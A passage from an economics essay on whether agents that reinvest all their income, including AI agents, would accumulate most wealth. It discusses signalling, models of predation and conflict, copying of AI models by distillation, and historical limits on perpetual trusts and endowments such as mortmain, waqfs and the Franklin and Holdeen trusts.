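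Too much slack is also harmful. In 1996 Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies and found the most innovation at intermediate levels of slack. The survey relied on managers' own estimates, but the pattern matches the (1 − x)·r(x) model, in which some spending helps and more eventually hurts.

### When the workers are machines

Most reasons for paying workers generously disappear when machines replace them. Machines do not resign over pay, and better meals do not make them healthier. They need electricity and repairs, but the return r already accounts for those costs. High pay could still make sense for the few people with access to valuable equipment. Doubling the salaries of ten engineers who earn $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, a small price for protecting a $1 billion data centre from theft or sabotage.

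Machines still need spare capacity. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for a single machine gives

average wait = average job length × u/(1 − u)

where u is the fraction of time that the machine is busy. At 95% use, a customer waits for 19 times the length of an average job. At 80%, the wait is only four times as long. A company that sells fast answers may therefore earn more by leaving some of its machines idle. Experiments also remain useful for as long as there is something to discover.

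AI has already weakened one signal, the tailored job application, by making it easy to imitate. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on the website Freelancer.com in a 2025 paper, *Making Talk Cheap*. Employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job before language models became available, but not afterwards. In the researchers' model of the market, when written applications no longer work as signals, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

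That could push people toward signals that AI cannot write for them, such as years of study, or toward direct tests. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who can partly judge ability for themselves. Some able workers then skip the costly education, and signalling declines as employers get better at judging ability.

Bostrom (2004, *The Future of Human Evolution*) suggested that advanced agents might be able to prove their qualities through audits instead of display. Professional lenders already care more about bank statements than about expensive watches. An auditor who could inspect an agent directly might verify its abilities with little effort, while a false report would remain hard to obtain. Bostrom also noted that much display in nature serves to attract mates, which agents that reproduce by copying themselves do not need.

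A verified record can still mislead. If someone runs 1,024 copies of a trading program that has an even chance of beating the market each year, one copy on average will beat it ten years in a row. An accurate record of that copy would impress customers who couldn't see the other 1,023. Records also become less informative when developers update the model. And a program that behaved well with small sums might not do so with large ones.

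An agent could deal with the last problem by offering a deposit that it loses if it cheats. An agent that could steal $1 million from a customer, for example, might put up $1.5 million. If the deposit is held in bonds that earn 5% while machines earn 30%, the agent gives up $375,000 a year in returns. It could avoid most of that cost by pledging machines that it continues to use. This kind of signal favours accumulators, because an agent that has saved more has more to pledge.

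AI agents may still need to advertise to people who don't read audits or trust the auditors. But if most of their customers are other AI agents that can check a record in seconds, a celebrity endorsement would probably add little.

### If every useful expense is an investment

An agent that spends a ninth of its income on useful display could be called a pure reinvestor, because it is investing in its reputation. Veblen called a patron's spending on his followers "an investment". Economists face the same ambiguity with education. Autor contrasts Spence's signaling model with the older view that education makes people more productive. A student may bear the same costs and receive the same wage in both, but education raises the economy's output only in the older view.

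If reinvestment means any spending that raises growth, then "reinvestors win" means only that the agents whose wealth grows fastest end up with the most wealth, which no evidence could contradict.

Testing the claim requires defining reinvestment before finding out which agents win. Under one workable rule, an expense counts as reinvestment only if it buys an asset that earns income and that the agent could sell. Machines, land and shares qualify, but banquets and wages do not. Some cases are less clear and also need to be settled in advance. For example, a company can sell a famous brand, but accountants usually treat the advertising that built it as an expense.

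Under this rule, an agent with s = 1 is sure to win only when no other kind of spending raises the return by enough to make up for the lost reinvestment. The table shows how agents with different spending habits fare when signals, such as display, raise returns.

| How the agent uses its income | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| One ninth on useful display, the rest reinvested | 23.7% |
| One ninth on useful display, 10% on private pleasures, the rest reinvested | 21.0% |
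| Everything reinvested | 20% |
| One ninth on private pleasures, the rest reinvested | 17.8% |

An agent that spends the best amount on display can therefore spend up to 13.9% of its income on pleasure and still grow at least as fast as a pure reinvestor. But it grows more slowly than an agent that spends the same amount on display and nothing on pleasure.

Selection removes only spending that does not pay for itself in growth, so the winners' spending should change when its usefulness does. Suppose banquets cost a ninth of an agent's income, and audits that cost 1% become just as persuasive. An agent that switches to audits then grows by 26.4% a year instead of 23.7%. If another agent keeps giving banquets because it enjoys them, its share of their combined wealth falls from half to 1% in about 170 years.

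## Predation on those who accumulate

Displaying wealth can win over lenders and customers, but it also attracts thieves. An agent that never spends anything may attract less attention than one that gives banquets, but a fortune in data centres, land and factories is hard to hide.

In the growth equation, λ includes the share of wealth that predators take each year. If both earn 30%, a pure reinvestor's wealth grows six percentage points a year faster than that of a consumer who reinvests 80%. To cancel this gap, predators must take six percentage points a year more from the reinvestor than from the consumer. Losing half of a fortune every 11.6 years has the same effect, because ln 2/0.06 is about 11.6.

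Predators may take a larger share of a larger fortune because attacks have fixed costs. Suppose a robbery costs $5 million to plan and has a 10% chance of taking half the victim's wealth. It is worth attempting only if the victim has more than $100 million.

If λ rises with relative wealth, it can cap the reinvestor's lead. Suppose the consumer loses nothing, and the reinvestor's λ rises by one percentage point each time its wealth doubles relative to the consumer's. The lead stops growing when the reinvestor is 64 times as rich as the consumer and holds 98.5% of their combined wealth. If λ rises by three points per doubling, the lead stops growing when the reinvestor is four times as rich and holds 80%.

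### How spending on force decides who wins

Economists usually model a struggle over wealth as a contest in which each side's chance depends on how much it spends on force. The most common formula, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980, is

A's chance of winning = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where A and B are the two sides' spending and m measures how decisive an advantage is. If A spends twice as much as B, it wins 67% of the time when m is 1, 80% when m is 2 and 94% when m is 4. The result can also represent the share of the prize that A takes.

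*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) shows how wasteful such a contest can be. If two identical sides compete for $200 million and m is 1, each spends $50 million on force and has an even chance of winning. Each therefore expects a net gain of $50 million, half of what it would get if they split the money peacefully. But if one side disarmed, the other could take everything with a tiny force, so neither dares to.

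The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that countries do sometimes live in peace or surrender without losing everything. He proposed a formula based on the difference in spending instead of the ratio:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of spending matters. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on force, and the second spends nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize. Hirshleifer thought this formula suited conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor and victors tire. An owner whose wealth is scattered and hard to find might therefore do better to lose some of it than to defend it all.

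### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a simple version of the model, in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and buying force, and then they fight over all the goods. Suppose one side has $140 million, the other has $60 million, and m is 1. Each spends $50 million on force, which is half of their average resources. They use the rest to produce $100 million of goods, and each can expect to get half. The poorer side's share rises from 30% to 50%, but it ends up with $50 million instead of the $60 million it started with.

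Each side spends $50 million on force, because another dollar spent on it would bring both sides the same gain and reduce their production by the same amount. That $50 million is 83% of the poorer side's resources but only 36% of the richer side's.

The result weakens if the poorer side can't match the richer side's spending, and it reverses if force is decisive enough. The table shows the richer side's expected share of goods in the same model.

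| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side starts with 80% | Richer side starts with 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 78% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 79% | 95% |
| 4 | 85% | 97% |

The paradox also depends on how production works. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it may fail if each side's production has diminishing returns.

Higher productivity can also weaken an agent's position. When two agents have equal resources and m is 1, an agent four times as productive as its rival gets only a third of the goods. It loses more output by moving resources out of production, so it arms less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work by Francisco Gonzalez in which an agent may refuse a better technology even if it is free, because adopting it would lead rivals to arm more heavily.

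Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for it. Participants mostly fought about as much as self-interest predicts, though those who kept the same partner showed signs of learning to cooperate. The experiments could not reproduce a struggle in which the winner permanently disarms the loser.

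*Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) studies contests in which the winner gains an advantage in the next one, perhaps by taking control of the army. This makes victory more valuable, and fighting can intensify as the sides become more unequal.

### How much to spend on protection

An accumulator that reinvests a fraction (1 − x) of its income and spends the fraction x on protection grows at

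g = (1 − x)·r − λ(x)

Suppose the return r is 30%, an unprotected owner loses 12% of its wealth a year, and each 5% of income spent on guards halves the loss rate. Without guards, the owner's wealth grows by 18% a year. Spending about 12% of income on guards maximizes growth, at 24.1% a year, and reduces the loss to about 2% of wealth a year. That is barely faster than the 24% growth of an owner who saves 80% of its income and is never robbed.

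It may also be possible to stop attacks altogether. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguish weapons, used to take wealth, from fortifications, used to protect it. They examine the conditions under which nobody buys weapons and property is completely secure.

To see what this might require, suppose an attacker who spends G on weapons takes the following share of a fortune protected by H of fortifications:

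θG / (θG + H)

θ measures how effective weapons are compared with fortifications. If the fortune is worth W, the first dollar spent on weapons brings in θW/H dollars, so an attack is unprofitable if H is at least θW. If θ is 0.02 and the owner must pay for fortifications every year, protecting $1 billion costs $20 million a year. That is about 7% of the owner's income at a 30% return and 40% at a 5% return.

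The required spending stays at 2% of wealth however large the fortune becomes. If the consumer needs the same protection, both agents' growth rates fall by two percentage points and the gap between them doesn't change. The need for protection favours the consumer only if the reinvestor must spend a larger share of its wealth on it than the consumer does.

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, follow two families over many generations, one of which may prey on the other. When the predator is much poorer than its victim, the victim tolerates the losses, because preventing them would cost more. Over time, the predator's inherited wealth grows relative to the victim's, and the victim's property becomes less secure. Eventually the victim builds enough fortifications to deter attacks. Its property is then secure, but it accumulates productive capital even more slowly than when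 it tolerated predation.

*Predation and Accumulation* therefore suggests that people with growing fortunes should vary the share of income they spend on defence. They may do best to spend little at first and then suddenly much more. *Defense expenditure and economic growth under external predation* (2013) describes a similar path for a country facing a foreign predator, with phases of submission, tolerance and full protection.

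### Roving and stationary bandits

How much predators take also depends on how long they expect to stay. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits with a "stationary bandit", a dictator who takes control of an area and turns theft into taxation. Competing roving bandits leave people with little reason to invest. A secure dictator gains from protecting producers and keeping the peace, because a richer population pays more tax.

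A dictator who expects to lose power soon behaves more like a roving bandit. Suppose a machine is worth $100 and its owner pays $10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a dictator who expects to rule for 20 years would collect $200 in tax by leaving the machine alone, but one who expects to rule for only five years would collect $50, so seizing the machine is more profitable.

By this reasoning, a secure dictator should welcome pure reinvestors, because their growing fortunes will yield more tax later. But Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) points out that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have cared more about power than revenue. A ruler with much to lose may also resist reforms that would make people rich and free enough to overthrow him.

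Garfinkel and Skaperdas give similar reasons for doubt. Merchants who grow rich may demand a share of power, and new roads can help rebels reach the capital. A very strong ruler also has trouble convincing anyone that taxes will stay low. Such a ruler may pose the greatest danger to the largest private fortunes, even if seizing them reduces future revenue.

### Gaining by harming rivals

An agent can also increase its share of wealth by making its rivals poorer, even if it takes nothing from them. Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may improve its chances against competitors by giving up some profit, provided they lose more. He called this behaviour "spiteful".

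Suppose two firms make the same product at $10 a unit, and its price is $100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each firm maximises its profit given the other's output, each makes 30 units and earns $900. If one firm spitefully increases its output to 45 units, the price falls from $40 to $25. Its own profit falls to $675, but its rival's falls to $450. If both started with the same capital and can grow only out of their own profits, the spiteful firm could consume a third of its profit and still keep pace with a rival that reinvests everything.

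The example assumes the rival doesn't respond. If the rival cuts its output to 22.5 units to limit the damage, the aggressive firm earns about $1,013, more than it did originally, and the rival earns about $506.

If both firms become aggressive, neither benefits. The economist Radi notes that in Schaffer's two-firm model with equal, constant costs, the only output that survives selection is the one at which price equals cost. In the example, both firms then make 45 units and earn no profit, so neither can grow by reinvesting profits.

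Spite also has little value if most of an agent's rivals are in other industries. A firm that gives up $225 to harm one competitor falls behind every firm outside its market. The tactic becomes more useful as wealth concentrates in the hands of a few owners. A pure reinvestor can also use spite, so Schaffer's result is a better argument against the success of profit maximisers than against that of maximal reinvestment.

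### Copying another company's AI model

Some valuable assets are easy to copy. In distillation, developers train an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies used millions of requests, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies wrote that distillation significantly reduced the time and money these companies needed to develop their models.

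In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were willing to act against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

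It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. AsiaOne quotes a US official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' accusations nor separate figures from Anthropic measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry.

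The owner of a copied model still has the original, so copying lowers the owner's return, r, instead of raising λ. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that becomes obsolete after two years. After running costs, the company earns $200 million a month until a competitor copies the model, and $20 million a month after that. The competitor spends $200 million on its copy and also earns $20 million a month. The table shows each company's total profit as a percentage of what it spent.

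| Time until a copy appears | Original developer | Copier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 164% | 20% |
| 6 months | 56% | 80% |

Copying can therefore make following more profitable than leading, but copiers depend on someone else to make the next advance. In a November 2024 paper described by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train an Alibaba model, a technique known as distillation. They warned that relying too heavily on it could stifle original work. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Copies still need computing power, so data centre owners can earn money from both originals and copies.

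AI companies must also guard against hackers and dishonest employees. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the complete model without paying to train it. This would harm the owner more than distillation, but like distillation, it would mainly reduce future profits.

A pure reinvestor can respond to copying by investing in something harder to copy, or by becoming a copier. Copying poses the same problem for a consumer who owns an AI company as for a reinvestor who owns one. It therefore mainly changes what is worth investing in. It narrows the gap in growth between reinvestors and consumers only if reinvestors depend more on assets that others can copy.

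### When large fortunes are safer

Larger fortunes may also be cheaper to protect relative to their size. A square field of one square kilometre needs four kilometres of wall, but one of 100 square kilometres needs only 40. A security system that costs $10 million a year takes 10% of a $100 million fortune but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. The American agencies advised AI companies to look for unusual patterns of use, give less useful answers to suspected copiers and share information about them. Once a company has built a system to do this, it can use the same system for millions of customers.

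If protection gets cheaper with size, predation hurts small owners most and speeds up concentration. How much protection an owner needs also depends on the technology of conflict. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that when defence has a strong advantage, countries need few arms to deter attacks. An accumulator in that position could keep reinvesting nearly all of its income.

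Several weak predators may also struggle to cooperate against a strong owner. In one of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, members of a group first fight outsiders for a prize and then fight each other over how to divide it. By their formula, if three people oppose one person who is as capable as each of them, the group wins 10% of the time. Each member expects to keep only a ninth of the prize after the second fight, and hopes the others will do most of the fighting against outsiders. If the members could make a binding agreement to share the prize equally, they would win 25% of the time.

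Accumulators may also prey on others. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that caring about the future can make war more attractive, because defeating a rival now may bring an advantage for many years. A pure reinvestor has more reason than most to value that advantage. If the reinvestor in the earlier example could take 6% of the consumer's wealth each year at no cost to itself, its share of their combined wealth would rise from half to 99% in 35 years instead of 77.

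Even the strongest predator may face rivals of its own size. Hirshleifer suggested that when force is very decisive, one side can defeat all the others and end the fighting. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that rulers who gained such control over their subjects went on to fight neighbouring rulers, and that succession struggles often followed.

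## Historical limits on institutions that accumulate forever

Rulers took some of history's largest fortunes from institutions that had no natural lifespan. A monastery has no heirs to divide or sell its land. A trust, in which trustees manage property for someone else's benefit, can last for centuries, and its founder can order the trustees to reinvest the income for as long as it lasts. These institutions are the closest thing history offers to a test of what happens to owners that reinvest all their income.

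The historical record is an imperfect test of long-term compounding. Monasteries and religious endowments spent much of their income and grew largely through new gifts, so they are better evidence about confiscation than about compounding. Few private trusts have tried to compound for a century or more, and the best-documented ones began with modest sums.

### Church land in England

In medieval England, the king and other lords collected payments when a landholder died or left land to a child, and could seize the land of a traitor. As *Statutes of Mortmain* explains, a religious corporation never died, never came of age and could not be convicted of treason. Once an abbey owned land, those payments stopped permanently. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

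An encyclopedia entry, *Mortmain*, traces the first restriction to the 1217 version of Magna Carta. Edward I strengthened it with statutes in 1279 and 1290. According to Fordham University's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, the aim was to keep land subject to royal control and taxation.

The Crown soon sold licences that let religious houses acquire land despite mortmain law, and came to treat the licences as a source of revenue. Some houses avoided the law, and Thorney Abbey alone did so scores of times between 1279 and 1348. An abbey could also have a friend own the land while it collected the rent, an arrangement that an old Encyclopaedia Britannica article, *Mortmain*, identifies as the origin of the modern trust. Parliament closed this loophole in 1391. Mortmain law made it more expensive for abbeys to expand but did not take away the land they already had.

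In 1536, under Henry VIII, Parliament closed the religious houses with incomes below £200 a year. By 1540 the Crown had dissolved the rest, about 800 houses in all, and taken their land. It sold much of the land, mostly to nobles and gentry, to pay for wars. The dissolution came more than 250 years after the first of Edward's statutes, when gifts to monasteries had been declining for generations. Henry's need for money and his break with the Pope explain the timing better than alarm at the abbeys' growth does.

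Many American states banned charitable trusts soon after independence, partly because the English statute they were based on let the Church of England supervise trustees, according to Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2022). The states later allowed these trusts again.

### Buddhist treasuries and Islamic endowments

Chinese monasteries under the Tang dynasty (618–907) came closer to compounding, because many of them lent grain, cloth and money at interest. They called their permanent lending funds "inexhaustible treasuries", since they were supposed to spend only the interest. The most famous treasury belonged to the Huadu monastery in the capital, Chang'an. Emperor Xuanzong ordered that treasury closed in 713.

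In 845 Emperor Wuzong's government destroyed, by its own count, more than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller shrines, and returned about 260,000 monks and nuns to the tax rolls. Officials confiscated monastery land and melted bronze statues into coins. Wuzong wanted to recover lost tax revenue, and he also favoured Daoism over Buddhism. He died the next year, and his successor let monasteries reopen.

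Under Islamic law, an owner could permanently dedicate property as a waqf, an endowment whose income supported a mosque, a school, a hospital or the founder's own descendants. Nobody could lawfully sell the property afterward. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that rich families used waqfs partly to protect their wealth, because rulers hesitated to seize property dedicated to God. By commonly cited estimates, waqfs came to hold about an eighth of Egypt's farmland and half of Algeria's.

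The protection often lasted for centuries, but not forever. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized many endowments in the 1470s, and his son gave many of them back. From 1826 an Ottoman ministry took control of the income of major waqfs. France took over Algerian endowments after its invasion in 1830, and Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952.

These cases show that immortal owners can lose everything, but the average loss could still be small. Suppose a reinvestor spreads its wealth over many countries, and each country confiscates the wealth held there about once every 250 years. The reinvestor would then lose an average of about 0.4% of its wealth a year. At a 30% return, it would have to lose six percentage points a year to give up its lead over the 80% saver. A reinvestor with all its wealth in one country would fare much worse.

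### Families that tied up their land

Landowning families wanted the same permanence. Under a fee tail, land passed from one heir to the next, and the current holder was not supposed to sell it. This protected a fortune from a spendthrift heir but did not make anyone reinvest the rent. English lawyers found ways to break fee tails in the fifteenth century, and Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished them one to two centuries ago.

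English judges developed the rule against perpetuities at the end of the seventeenth century. In its classic form, the rule makes a future right to property valid only if the right is certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was created. A man could leave land to an unborn grandchild, but not to whoever headed the family 300 years later. *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* describes the rule's purpose as limiting one generation's control over the property of later ones.

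The rule against perpetuities allowed a trust to last about a century, and Topham explains in *The Rule Against Accumulation* that no separate rule stopped it from compounding for that long. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, took advantage of this. He left most of his fortune, about £600,000, to trustees who were to buy land and reinvest the income until every son and grandson alive at his death had died. The money would then go to his eldest male descendants. One forecast put the final sum at £19 million.

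The courts upheld Thellusson's will because it obeyed the rule against perpetuities. In 1800 Parliament passed the Accumulations Act, which limited accumulation under later wills to 21 years in most cases. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's trust, which continued until 1856, and in 1859 the House of Lords decided who the heirs were. At a return of only 3%, the fortune would have grown to about £3.5 million, but according to *Thellusson v Woodford*, an encyclopedia article on the case, heavy expenses left the heirs with not much more than the original bequest.

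The Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt had a similar result. He died in 1919 and made most of his descendants wait for their inheritance until 21 years after the death of his last grandchild. The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) puts his estate at $40 million to $90 million. In 2011, twelve heirs divided what press reports put at about $100 million. The estate therefore grew by at most 1% a year, while prices rose about 13-fold. Readers of The Faculty Lounge disagreed about the reason. One accused the trustees of robbing the heirs, while another pointed out that much of the money may have been in a declining family business.

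### Franklin's two experiments

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) describes how each city was to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. At the end of that second century, he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, which the city and state would share.

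Vierling estimates that Boston's fund reached about $383,000 after 100 years, instead of the expected $638,000. The city spent its share on a technical school, which opened in 1908. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie matched that share, then $408,396.48, with his own money (*Franklin Foundation v. Boston*, Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1957).

The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* gives final balances of more than $4.6 million for Boston and $2.3 million for Philadelphia. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined total at $6.5 million in 1991, compared with the $36 million Franklin had forecast. (Vierling believed that Philadelphia had spent its money immediately, but he was mistaken.)

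Boston's figures are good enough to divide the shortfall among its causes. The baseline is the amount £1,000 ($4,867 at Vierling's exchange rate) would have grown to if Boston had earned the return Franklin expected and spent nothing for 200 years.

| Step | Fund after 200 years |
| --- | --- |
| Expected growth, nothing spent | $83.5 million |
| After the planned spending at year 100 | $19.8 million |
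| With actual growth in the first century (4.5% a year, not 5%) | $11.9 million |
| With actual growth in the second century (4.0% a year, not 5%) | $4.6 million |
| Lost to confiscation | Nothing |

The planned spending reduced the final sum by a factor of 4.2, and slow growth reduced it by another factor of 4.3. Measured by these factors, each accounts for about half of the gap between Boston's fund and a fund that earned 5% and reinvested everything.

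The growth rates include the effects of low returns, fees, bad loans and idle money, so they don't show how much each contributed. The Christian Science Monitor lists defaults, incompetence, poor records and graft among the cities' problems. Borrowers also became hard to find. Apprenticeships had almost disappeared by Vierling's time, and Boston had put the money into policies with an insurance company.

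Management seems to have mattered a great deal. By Carosa's (2017) figures, Boston's fund had reached about 57% of Franklin's target in 1890 and Philadelphia's only 18%. Carosa blames Philadelphia's shortfall on politicians' control of its fund. But this comparison is weak evidence, since the two cities differed in other ways too.

American output in current dollars grew by roughly 5% a year over those two centuries, so even a perfectly managed fund that earned 5% and spent nothing would only have kept pace with the economy. Franklin's plan therefore does not show what happens to a reinvestor who earns more than the economy's growth rate.

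Governments largely left the plan alone. In 1958 Massachusetts passed a law to end the state's part of Boston's trust early, subject to a court's approval (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others*, 1960), but the trust ran its full term.

### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman, wanted to take Franklin's plan much further. He believed governments should fund themselves with income from enormous endowments instead of taxes. The United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975) counts some 186 agreements he made to create trusts, which were to last 500 or 1,000 years and then pay everything to Pennsylvania.

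His typical charitable trust was not quite a pure reinvestor. In year *n* of a 500-year trust, the trustees were to pay out *n*/500 of the income, mostly to the Unitarian church, and reinvest the rest. One trust paid the church $2.09 for 1947 and $1,273.36 for 1957. Over its whole life, such a trust would reinvest half of its income on average, in the sense that

growth over 500 years = e^(return × 500 / 2)

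At a 5% return, the fund would multiply about 270,000-fold. A 1,000-year trust on the same plan would multiply about 72 billion-fold.

In his will, Holdeen calculated that one cent invested at 4% for 1,000 years would become a thousand trillion dollars, although he valued all the property in the world at less than one trillion. So nobody could earn 4% for that long unless the rest of the economy grew too. The New York Times still warned in 1961 that one of the trusts "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure", as quoted in Longreads' *Trust Issues* (2011).

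The tax authorities fought Holdeen and his heirs for decades, arguing among other things that he still controlled the money, but the Tax Court mostly ruled against the authorities in 1975. The Unitarians posed a more serious challenge when they sued in 1971 to receive all the income. Their lawyers argued that piling up money for 500 or 1,000 years was unreasonable and potentially dangerous (Kinsella, 2010).

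The church won in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979). The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania relied on its own 1964 decision, which rejected a 400-year accumulation and allowed a charitable trust to accumulate income only as far as is reasonable given its purposes and circumstances. The court declared Holdeen's instructions to accumulate void from the day he created the trusts, so the church received both the income already saved and all future income. By one estimate, the trusts then held more than $12 million, roughly a millionth of American household wealth.

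Holdeen had helped to bring about this result. He knew that a court might object, so he wrote that any income the trustees could not lawfully accumulate should go to the Unitarians, which gave the church a strong reason to prove that the accumulation was unlawful. He had also predicted that civilisation had reached a stage where governments would leave property alone unless it unjustly conflicted with the common welfare, and the court found that his trusts conflicted with public policy.

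### The foundation payout rule

American law also limits accumulation by private foundations, charities that usually depend on one donor or family. By the 1960s, critics in Congress objected that donors received immediate tax deductions while charities might wait indefinitely for the money. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required foundations to pay out the larger of their net income and a set percentage of their investment assets. Congress fixed the percentage at 5% in 1976 and dropped the net income requirement in 1981. A foundation that pays out too little now owes a penalty tax of 30% of the shortfall, and 100% if it still does not distribute the money.

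The 1969 act also taxed foundations' investment income at 4%, a rate that Congress later lowered. In *Whelan Estate*, a 1972 Pennsylvania case, a small fund needed an estimated 30 to 40 years to grow to $100,000, and the new tax was one of the arguments against waiting.

A payout rule based on assets limits accumulation less as returns rise. The table compares a foundation that pays out 5% of its assets a year with a person who reinvests 80% of income.

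| Return | Foundation's growth | Person's growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 24% |
| 100% | 95% | 80% |

At ordinary returns, the rule reverses the growth gap and the foundation falls behind, but at returns above 25% the foundation pulls ahead again. Trammell and Patel make the same point about an automated economy, where they expect returns many times higher than 5% to make the minimum "close to meaningless" unless Congress raises it. (They also mention a minimum spending rule for individuals.) The original requirement to pay out all net income would have kept up better with rising returns, but it mostly exempted long-term capital gains, so a foundation could still have grown by holding shares that rose in price.

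Foundations can also satisfy the rule without giving money directly to working charities. Reasonable administrative expenses for their charitable work count towards the 5%. Grants to donor-advised funds can count too. These accounts invest donations until the donor recommends a charity, and they have no payout requirement of their own.

### The return of the perpetual trust

Congress restricted foundations but accidentally encouraged private trusts to last forever. In 1986 it imposed a tax on wealth that passes to grandchildren or later generations, but exempted the first $1 million from each donor (now $15 million). A trust funded only with exempt money never owes this tax, no matter how large it grows or how long it lasts.

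In *From Here to Eternity*, Waggoner (2011) notes that Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but that few people wanted them until the exemption created demand. Waggoner's *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* describes how banks and other interest groups then lobbied state legislatures to repeal their perpetuity limits. Delaware abolished its limit for most property in 1995. Nevada now allows trusts to last 365 years, and Tennessee allows 360.

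The tax advantage can be large. A fortune taxed at 40% every 30 years loses about 1.7% a year on average. A trust that avoids this tax grows about 1.7 percentage points faster each year, provided its trustees reinvest as much. They may reinvest less, because a perpetual trust can pay its income to the family.

Other countries have relaxed their limits for different reasons. The Law Reform Commission's *Rule against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000) recommended that Ireland abolish the rule because it often struck down reasonable family gifts and harmless business agreements. Ireland did so in 2009, the same year that England's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* set a single limit of 125 years. The Act also let new private trusts accumulate income for that whole period, but kept a 21-year limit for most charitable trusts.

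Limits measured in years, like a fixed payout, restrain accumulation less when returns are high. Over 21 years, a fund that reinvests everything grows about threefold at a 5% return, but more than 500-fold at 30%.

### Confiscation or bad management

This history may show that societies reliably stop institutions that try to accumulate forever. Governments seized monasteries and waqfs, Parliament acted within three years of Thellusson's death, and Pennsylvania's courts ended Holdeen's scheme while it was still tiny. Alternatively, most such funds may fail through poor management long before anyone needs to stop them.

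Among private trusts, the second reading fits better. The Thellusson, Burt and Franklin trusts all ran their full terms but ended with much less than steady compounding would have produced. Public trustees can mismanage even a simple fund. Nonprofit Issues' *Trustee for Charity Must Invest Income-Only Fund for Growth* describes one that John Adams, the second American president, created in 1822. The city of Quincy, Massachusetts, managed it for a girls' school, which received the income. The fund's value fell from about $383,000 in 1953 to $345,000 in 2005, while prices rose about sevenfold. According to Goodwin's *The Woodward Case* (2014), the city had ignored a bank's advice to put 60% of the money into shares and kept almost everything in bonds. A court ordered the city to pay $3 million, though a higher court reversed part of that ruling.

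Among religious institutions, confiscation did more damage. But it often came centuries late, and some rulers or their successors reversed it. The recent repeal of perpetuity limits also suggests that societies don't reliably protect themselves from endless accumulation, particularly if wealthy families and their banks help write the law.

It is difficult to tell how common each kind of failure would be without the other. A fund that grows by 1% a year never becomes large enough to alarm a government, and if a court stops a fund after 35 years, nobody can find out whether its trustees would have wasted the money later. An online debate titled *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* is partly about whether the risk of confiscation rises with size. One participant thought that it very plausibly does, while according to a passage quoted there, too few long-term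 trusts exist to support firm conclusions.

The evidence suggests that the risk of seizure rises with size, since rulers short of money had little reason to take anything as small as Franklin's funds. The evidence is not conclusive, because the institutions that lost the most were also old, conspicuous and often politically weak.

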